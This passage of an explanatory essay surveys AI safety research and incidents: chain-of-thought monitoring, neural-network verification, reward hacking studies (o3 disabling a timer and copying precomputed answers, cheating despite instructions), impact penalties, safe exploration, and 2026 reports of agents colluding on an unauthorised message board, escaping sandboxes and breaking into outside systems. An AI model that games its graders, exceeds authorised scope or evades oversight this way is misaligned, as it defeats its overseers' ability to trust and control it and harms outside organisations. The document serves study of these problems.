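Whether this can be reversed depends on the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause this. Those were two of the main dangers in the position paper. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work silently. If ordinary progress in capability can erode monitorability, a company can't protect it just by avoiding known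 mistakes.

Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI released Astra because the model respected security and safety limits better than Sol in its own tests. But Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and judged that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore weak evidence either way. Greater transparency would help to check the tests that justify accepting less transparency.

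Astra also provides a direct test of Steinhardt's claim. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the Institute examined a group of runs that were more likely than most to involve targets outside the permitted scope. Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs, yet still often attacked such targets. Visible reasoning helps only if somebody is watching, which is why OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools and has its internal system alert people who can stop it.

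The study of models' written reasoning has become a research program since 2025, with standard tests and several groups working on it. Written reasoning is the form of transparency that takes the least effort to get. Developers got it as a by-product of making models more capable, and they may lose it as they make models more capable still.

### Stating a property and proving it

A proof would establish how a system behaves without anyone having to watch it. Steinhardt distinguishes the difficulty of stating what the system should do from the difficulty of proving that it does it. His example is speech transcription, where it is unclear what formal language could express the claim that a system transcribes almost perfectly.

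A program sorts a list of numbers correctly if its output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input, and a computer can check both. A transcription is correct if the text matches what the speaker said, but no formula can pick out what the speaker said from the recording. One could define it as the output of another transcription system, but then the proof would show only that the two systems agree, including where the other one is wrong.

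In August 2015, according to notes by Open Philanthropy, Steinhardt said that computer scientists could verify only low-level requirements, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't or that a number stays within a range. Even these proofs can fail in practice, because they describe a simplified machine. A program proven never to output a secret key may still reveal it by taking slightly longer for some keys than for others. Steinhardt expected such gaps between proof and practice to widen as systems interacted more with the real world.

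### How a verifier works

Researchers did find one property of neural networks that is easy to state. A classifier gives each possible label k a score f_k(x) for an input x and chooses the highest. Suppose it gives a picture x the label c. The property is that no small change to the picture alters the label:

f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other label k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, and ε is the largest change allowed. A verifier can cover every picture within that limit at once, whereas no test could try them all.

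Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The network scores label A above label B whenever the margin m = h₂ − h₁ is positive. At x = (2, 1), h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and m = 2, so the label is A. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.6, x₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and x₂ between 0.4 and 1.6.

The quickest check is to follow these ranges through the network. The smallest possible h₂ is 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, and the largest possible h₁ is 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2. So m is at least 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which doesn't settle the question. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses x₁ = 1.4 for one unit and x₁ = 2.6 for the other at the same time.

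The verifier then splits the problem into two cases at h₁, the unit whose behaviour is uncertain. If x₁ ≥ x₂, both units are active and m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ < x₂, h₁ is 0 and m = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. The margin is positive in both cases, so the label is A for every allowed input. With ε = 1.2 the proof would fail, because x = (2, −0.2) gives m = −0.4. The verifier would return that input as a counterexample.

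Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce over a billion. Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating much tighter bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these programs, every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's networks range from aircraft controllers with 300 hidden units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Most are far smaller than VGG-16, and some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only a few pixels to change. GPT-3, from 2020, had over a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

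The guarantees also come with lower accuracy. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues reported a network, built to be easy to verify, that classified about 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. For about 35% of the pictures, they could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

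This property is weaker than what people want, because a label that doesn't change near a particular picture can still be wrong. It also doesn't cover pictures from another camera or hospital, which differ by far more than ε. The aircraft controllers are a better case for proof, because engineers can specify what they should do, such as not ordering a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. But they operate in a narrow domain, where Steinhardt already thought the existing tools worked well.

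### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed a way round the size of modern models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want every system to come with three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
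- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't

A huge network can propose a plan for an electricity grid, for example, and a much simpler program approves the plan only if there is a proof that no line will overload. Nobody then has to prove anything about the inside of the network. The strongest argument for this approach is that a proof about a model's plan holds even if the model suspects it is being tested.

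Andrew Dickson objected, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that proofs are about symbols, not the world. A proof that a plan is safe is only as reliable as the world model it uses, and for the threats people fear most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has anything close to an accurate model of the human body, let alone society. Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution. That works for a power grid, where the laws of physics are known and engineers have agreed limits for each line. For a general assistant, a model cautious enough to be safe might block almost everything, and someone would still have to define harm in writing.

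Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing the approach in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. ARIA originally planned to develop mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, fund specialised AI that would use them, and test the results in areas such as energy. By the end of 2025 it had shifted its focus to the tools, because general-purpose models were improving so fast at mathematics and programming that specialised ones looked less necessary. The programme's own applications are still trials in narrow domains.

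### When proofs become cheap

The notes of Steinhardt's 2015 conversation list Lean, then a young project at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, among the projects worth contacting. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a small program can check line by line. In 2026, AI systems write Lean proofs of new mathematical results, and nobody has to trust the AI because the checker rejects faulty steps.

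This removes a large part of one of Steinhardt's two difficulties, because verifying a large piece of ordinary software used to take experts years, and much of that work was writing proofs. It doesn't help with the other difficulty, which is specifying what the system should do. Suppose somebody specifies sorting as "the output is in ascending order" and forgets to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept the proof. Mathematicians have a mild version of this problem, because a person has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem. But they start from a precise theorem, whereas "transcribe what the speaker said" and "do no harm" have no precise statement to check against.

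Proofs that are easy to produce could still help people write better specifications. An AI could look for the strangest program that satisfies a draft, and whoever wrote the sorting rule would notice the missing requirement as soon as the program returned an empty list. But this finds only the gaps that a person recognises, so it still depends on human judgement.

Research on proving properties of neural networks has its own competition and has made steady gains, mostly for small networks and modest properties. Work on specifying what a complex system should do in the real world, which Steinhardt called a major open challenge, has stalled except in domains that engineers had already described in numbers. He told Open Philanthropy that researchers might take up the subject if they had better tools. They now have much better tools for proof, but they still have no specification for a speech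 transcriber.

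## Reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration

A program that returns an empty list can satisfy a careless specification of sorting. Such programs are harmless when a researcher invents them to expose the mistake, but reinforcement learning finds them on its own. It searches for whatever earns reward, so an agent can learn to exploit a gap in the reward formula repeatedly. Three of the problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds to Steinhardt's come from this kind of search. An agent may exploit the way its designers measure success, damage things that its objective ignores, or do harm while it is still learning.

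### Goals and the devices that measure them

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt imagines an AI with an "overly narrow goal" and assumes that it actually pursues that goal. He comes closest to reward hacking when he remarks that an agent can act in so many ways that people may misjudge how it will pursue its goal. This explains why designers fail to foresee a trick, but he leaves out that the agent can interfere with whatever measures its success, such as a camera, a test script or a person clicking on a rating. These are part of the agent's surroundings, and it can act on them as it can on anything else there. Most of the models Steinhardt discusses couldn't do this because, like a spam filter, they have no way to reach their labels.

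Amodei and colleagues list six general causes of reward hacking. Several of them concern the measurement and not the goal.

The cleaning robot that switches off its camera can only partly observe whether it has met its goal, so its designers reward it for seeing no messes. In theory, some reward formula based only on what the robot sees and does would always be as good as the true objective. In practice, the formula would often depend on such long chains of events that nobody could use it.

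Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a robot that cleans well normally uses a lot of bleach, so bleach use is a good measure of its cleaning until a designer rewards the robot for it. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

A measure can also reinforce itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, describes a case from this year. OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, but the model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI used those answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept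 mentioning goblins.

The cause of reward hacking furthest from Steinhardt's essay is tampering. A computer has to calculate the reward, so an agent that can affect enough of its surroundings could alter the program that does this or the sensor it relies on. Amodei and colleagues thought this would be particularly hard to prevent, and particularly worrying where a person supplies the reward, because the agent would have a reason to coerce that person. A broader goal would not prevent this, because even a perfect description of what people want has to run on a device that the agent might alter.

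"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also answers the objection that bad objectives only show bad design. It argues that if very different designers make the same kinds of mistake for the same reasons, those reasons are worth studying. In 2016 this was largely a prediction, since most research on the subject was theoretical.

### How far a measure can be pushed

The simplest version of Goodhart's law involves only noise. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both average zero. If both also follow a bell curve, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

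score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Answers picked for high scores will tend to have lower quality than their scores, but with this kind of noise, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Quality does fall, though, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it falls in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an experiment close to the sort that the 2016 paper called for. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between answers. They then optimized a language model for high scores on the small models and measured how the gold reward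 changed.

One way of pushing is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. For both, d measures how far the result has moved from the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which for the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)
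reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. To see the shape of the first curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score on the small reward model rises all the way down the table, so someone who could see only that score would conclude that 60,000 answers are better than 150. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its prediction for 60,000.

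Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the reward model, but its results didn't start to get worse any sooner. The most discouraging result was that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the best trade-off, although this may depend on the experimental settings.

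The curves describe the difference between two reward models. A person may disagree with both, so the curves give little information about mistakes that the large model shares with the small ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the answers.

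Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one this September. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

They proved this for a simplified problem, choosing among independent random values using comparisons, and then found that it fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well. The result implies that developers should let K grow with log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks reaching the downward part of the curve. It also implies that collecting more data helps only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much data gives about 25% more improvement.

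### Sudden changes

After the essay, Steinhardt worked on reward hacking with Pan and Bhatia. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), they deliberately gave agents slightly wrong rewards and then made the agents more capable, mostly by using larger networks. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game *Riverraid*. Each reward had a flaw that a sensible designer could overlook, such as giving one aim too little weight, measuring the right idea by the wrong quantity, or tracking traffic on only some of the roads.

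In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth, which the agent controls, is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 80 km/h and the average is 80. If it stops on the slip road forever, the other nine travel at 100 km/h and the average across all ten is 90. Small networks learned to join the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop.

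In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents improved. In four of these, once the agent passed a certain size, it switched to a different strategy, and the true reward dropped sharply while the measured reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. They also found that the measured and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would not have noticed a problem.

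These results connect reward hacking to a worry in Steinhardt's essay that an AI's capabilities might change too quickly for engineers to learn by trial and error. In these simulations, the sudden change came with network size rather than over time, but a designer who extrapolated from tests of smaller networks would have been just as unprepared for the next size up. The simulations were small and the researchers chose the rewards for their flaws, so the results show that such jumps can happen but not how common they are.

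### Models that know they are cheating

Early agents that gamed their rewards had no representation of what their designers wanted. For example, an agent that steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses in a racing game had no concept of a race. Language models usually do represent what their designers want, which might have been expected to reduce reward hacking.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one in which o3 had to write a very fast program. o3 instead wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

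METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in those tasks. On one of them, o3 cheated in every run. The rates for the two sets are probably underestimates, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

Telling the model to behave made little difference. METR added various instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times:

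| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs. People who did METR's tasks were paid for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

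METR points out that scores on these tests are not used as reward, so the cheating is evidence of what the models learned in earlier training. Rogero cites a more direct test, in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. The model favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed.

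By 2026 cheating had started to spoil the measurements themselves. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with those runs:

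| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Are left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule may seem the obvious one, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it, and counting the run as a failure hides that. METR relied on other benchmarks and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. (It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

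Other groups found similar behaviour in other companies' models. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark and judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, that results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's models, and that a third study found the opposite. Gao and colleagues' curves don't settle the question because they hold the flawed measure fixed, whereas developers keep changing theirs. There is better evidence that the cheating has become more elaborate, with models working through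 several steps to get around a block.

### What cheating teaches a model

Cheating at a programming test does little damage by itself, but a study Anthropic published in November 2025 found that learning to do it can have much wider effects. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. According to Rogero's summary, it also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though the training had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

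This resembles what Betley's group saw after training GPT-4o on insecure code, except that here the model learned the bad behavior by trial and error rather than from examples. Ordinary training on human preferences then made the model behave well in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

The most surprising remedy is what Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it develops much less of the other misconduct. Similarly, in the insecure code experiment, the misconduct didn't spread when the user had asked for insecure code. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works, and that later research found gaps in it. Because the researchers planted the documents and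 selected the vulnerable tasks, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such misconduct.

METR warns against penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating. The penalty discourages cheating that the monitor can see but lets other cheating continue, as OpenAI found when it penalised a model for writing about its cheating. METR would prefer developers to fix the flaw in the scoring program once a monitor finds it. It took some comfort from Sol's behaviour, because the model barely hid what it did and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models cheat much less. A fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because better conduct and better concealment would both produce it.

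### Paying for what gets broken

Steinhardt proposes to fix a narrow goal by having the system learn a more complete one. A robot that knew everything people care about would avoid breaking the vase. Researchers who work on side effects study whether designers can make the robot careful without first teaching it all that. The essay doesn't cover this question because the harm it describes comes from what a powerful system pursues, whereas the robot moving the box breaks the vase only because it is in the way.

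Amodei and colleagues suggest a penalty for changing the environment:

R′ = R − λ × d(state, baseline)

Here R is the reward for the task, d measures how different the room is from a baseline, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 20 for moving the box and loses 1 for each step. The route through the vase takes 10 steps, and the route around it takes 14. Suppose also that d counts the objects that have moved or broken since the start.

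| | Reward for the task | Objects changed | With λ = 3 | With λ = 5 | With λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | 2 (box and vase) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Round the vase | 6 | 1 (box) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if λ, the weight on the penalty, is 3, and does not move the box if λ is 7, because moving the box also counts as a change. The penalty works as intended only when λ is between 4 and 6, and the designer would have to know about the vase to work out that range.

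The choice of d also matters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which a designer can describe as either always changing or always the same.

The main concern in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the baseline against which changes are measured. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot loses points for every change, whoever causes it. When λ is 5, the robot loses 5 points if its owner eats an apple from the table, but snatching the apple away might take it only 1 step. It would therefore have a reason to stop people from changing anything.

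A better baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The apple then disappears in the baseline too, and the robot can ignore it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2018 how this can also go wrong. In one of their small simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it to safety. The vase would have broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a difference. Suppose the rescue earns 10, the extra step of putting the vase back subtracts 1, and λ is 5. An agent that leaves the vase safe gets 10 − 5 = 5, while one that collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt gets 10 − 1 = 9.

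Krakovna's group avoided this by updating the baseline at every step. They compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step, so the agent had no difference from earlier steps to cancel. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had pointed out that doing nothing isn't always harmless, since a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop.

### Keeping options open

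Krakovna's group also replaced the count of changed objects with a measure called relative reachability. It asks which states of the world the agent could still bring about, and charges only for those that have become harder to reach:

d = average over all states x of max(0, reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x))

Reach is 1 if the agent can get to x at once, less if it takes longer, and 0 if it never can. The room with the box has four states, since the box can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken. If we ignore the small reduction for delay, a robot that has carried the box round the vase can still reach all four states, so d is 0. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. The route through the vase is now worth 10 − 0.5λ and the route round it is worth 6. Any λ above 8 protects the vase, and no value is too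 high, because moving the box adds no penalty.

The drawback is that someone has to list the states, and a real office has far too many to list. The formula also treats a difference of one speck of dust the same as a difference of one vase.

In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a handful of other goals the agent might have had. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do from here on, and it pays whenever an action changes that estimate, compared with doing nothing for one step:

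R′ = R − λ × (sum of the changes, ignoring signs) / (sum of the estimates after doing nothing)

Suppose the other goals are to put the vase on a shelf, to reach the door and to collect broken china, with estimates of 10, 8 and 0. Knocking the vase over changes the estimates to 0, 8 and 6. The changes add up to 16, and dividing by the original total of 18 gives a penalty of 0.89λ. Stepping around the vase might only lower the estimate for the door from 8 to 7, for a penalty of 0.06λ. The goals needn't relate to what people value. In small simulations, randomly chosen ones worked.

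Because the formula ignores signs, it also penalises an agent for gaining abilities. Amodei and colleagues had wanted something like this, suggesting that a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it doesn't intend to use the water. They had considered penalising empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but found that a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit. Attainable utility does better on this example because the button would affect many goals. But Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the agent could get around the penalty by building a second machine to act for it while keeping its own abilities unchanged.

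The largest test was SafeLife, a set of puzzles that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019. It is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the state of their neighbours. The agent scores points for building or removing certain patterns, but the grid also contains patterns unrelated to its task, which one careless move can make collapse. This is close to the room full of vases that the 2016 paper proposed, with a new arrangement each time. Agents trained in the usual way learned the task but destroyed many of the unrelated patterns. In 2020 Turner and others trained agents with a penalty based on a single, randomly generated goal. These agents did the task nearly as well and avoided much of the damage.

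By the standard used for the other problems, research on impact penalties seems to have stalled. Krakovna's group later proposed rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks feasible, and Turner's group published some more theory, but few researchers now work on these penalties, and no major developer describes training its assistants with one.

Part of the reason is that impact penalties were meant for agents that don't know breaking a vase is bad, while language models have learned such things from text. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested that agents could learn what to avoid from many different tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Training on most of the internet's text does something similar by accident. Developers can also now tell an agent in plain words what it may touch. But an agent may understand an instruction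 and still not follow it, as o3 did when asked not to cheat.

### Damage during learning

Steinhardt worries about what a system does once people rely on it, while safe exploration concerns the earlier period when an agent knows too little to avoid harm. Amodei and colleagues observe that a person could learn about tigers by buying a book or buying a tiger, and that it takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer. An agent that explores by choosing actions at random will sometimes choose the dangerous option.

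Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration with hand-written rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they can list the possible disasters in advance. For other cases, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests learning from an expert's demonstrations, practising in simulation, asking a person before risky actions, or letting the agent explore freely only where it can always recover.

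Much of the research since then has used constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate count of harm. The agent receives a reward and, whenever it does something dangerous, a cost. Training looks for the behaviour that

maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ C

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, earning 30 an hour with 60 collisions, or carefully, earning 20 with 10 collisions. A designer who uses an ordinary penalty has to set a price per collision. Below 0.2 the robot always drives fast, and above 0.2 it always drives carefully. A designer who uses a constraint can simply say "no more than 25 collisions". The usual algorithm then adjusts the price by itself:

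new price = max(0, old price + step size × (collisions − 25))

The penalty for each collision rises while the robot has more collisions than the limit allows and falls when it has fewer. It settles around 0.2, and a robot that drives fast 30% of the time has exactly 25 collisions and gets a reward of 23. Adjusting the penalty this way would also help with the vase, where the right λ depended on facts the designer didn't have. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a collision, and a constraint can't prevent harm that isn't counted.

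In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which robots have to reach a place, press a button or push a box. The rooms contain hazards on the floor, moving obstacles and vases, like the one in the 2016 paper's example of side effects. They change from one attempt to the next, as that paper had recommended. The benchmark reports a robot's reward and cost (a measure of unsafe behavior) at the end of training, and its average cost over the whole of training, which measures how safely it explored.

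Robots trained only for reward did best at their tasks but had the most accidents. Those trained with an adjustable penalty for accidents kept to the accident limit fairly reliably but earned less reward. An algorithm designed to respect the limit at every update kept to it less reliably, apparently because its approximations were too rough.

Even the successful robots had many accidents before they learned to have few. The constraint applies to the behaviour at the end of training, and an agent that learns from accidents has to have some first. Those accidents don't matter in a simulator, but a real robot would need knowledge from elsewhere to avoid them, such as a model of its surroundings or a trusted policy that can take over.

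Researchers in robotics and control still work on constrained reinforcement learning and test their methods on successors to Safety Gym. These methods have also been applied to language models. In 2023, researchers at Peking University trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then used the same adjustable penalty to keep harm below a limit. This controls what the finished assistant says. To contain what a language model does during training, developers have relied on sandboxes, which are computers cut off from important systems.

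### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate from one another had been using an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), they were trying to get the program that scored their test to accept cheating as success.

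"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described most of this. An agent with enough freedom may interfere with whatever calculates its score, and once it finds an easy way to get a high score, it won't be inclined to stop. The incident also had side effects, because the agents' task did not take Hugging Face into account.

It fits safe exploration less well. On that problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes agents that do damage out of ignorance, like a robot that puts a wet mop in a socket. These agents did damage because they were good at what they were doing. The paper's advice to explore in simulation, or within limits that prevent irreversible harm, assumes that the agent can't leave. The paper also doesn't discuss agents that cooperate.

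In the cleaning robot example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the designer forgot to mention the vase, whereas in 2026 models went past limits that developers had set. GPT-6 Astra often did so in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises after considering the limits in its reasoning. This would still be a training failure if the rewards were for results and seldom for staying within the limits, which is plausible but not established. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigations into whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. Such an investigation could take months.

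Accidents also happened in tests that were not meant to connect to the outside world. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The agents may have mistaken the organisations' systems for practice targets. This is closer to distributional shift, or to a mistake by the people running the tests, than to reward hacking.

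Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models had spent over two months exploiting an internal software system before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI first responded with what the 2016 paper calls careful engineering. It removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they were on the internet. Amodei and colleagues had recommended sandboxes and warned that engineering wouldn't catch every bug, but they didn't anticipate that the agents would search for the remaining bugs faster than the engineers did.

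OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

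"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten remedies for reward hacking, and developers visibly use about three. One is engineering. Another is something like the paper's trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent should leave alone. Tests such as ImpossibleBench, which no model can pass honestly, work on this principle. The paper warned that a capable agent might see through a trip wire, and models do often recognise tests. The paper also proposed making the reward function itself an agent that looks for tricks, though it said this agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks. Developers partly follow this proposal when they use models to monitor other models.

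There is no sign that anyone responded with an impact penalty, a cap on rewards or a constrained algorithm. A constrained algorithm would have to penalise leaving the authorised scope, and the monitors needed to detect this missed it for two months. The closest thing to a pause in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is human oversight of exploration, which the paper describes as impractical if agents act too often or too fast for people to judge. A pause avoids this problem by stopping the agents. It also gives engineers time to examine a failure before the next version exists, which is the ordinary trial and error that Steinhardt feared AI would rule out.

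## Cyber-attacks, weapons and unemployment

Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* lists five routes to global catastrophe. The first is that people will use AI to carry out cyber-attacks, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone telling them to. The other four are cheap autonomous weapons, sudden unemployment, mis-optimization, and opaque systems that run institutions until people can no longer understand or control them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" develops only mis-optimization. It is limited to accidents, so it leaves out weapons that work as intended.

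### Adding up unlikely risks

Steinhardt's argument that unlikely risks can add up to a large one depends on how the risks are related. If each of the five has a 3% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one happening is about 14%. If they always happen together, that chance is 3%, however many risks are on the list.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and companies fail to keep up with AI. If they fail, each of the five disasters independently has a 15% chance of happening, and otherwise none happens. Each disaster still has a 3% chance overall (0.2 × 15%), and the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.85⁵), or about 11%.

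| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 15% |
| Independent | 14% |
| All depend on the same failure of institutions | 11% |
| Always happen together | 3% |

So the argument holds even if the risks are considerably dependent on each other. But if they share a cause, a first disaster would be a much worse sign, because it would show that institutions had failed, and the chance of each of the other disasters would rise from 3% to 15%.

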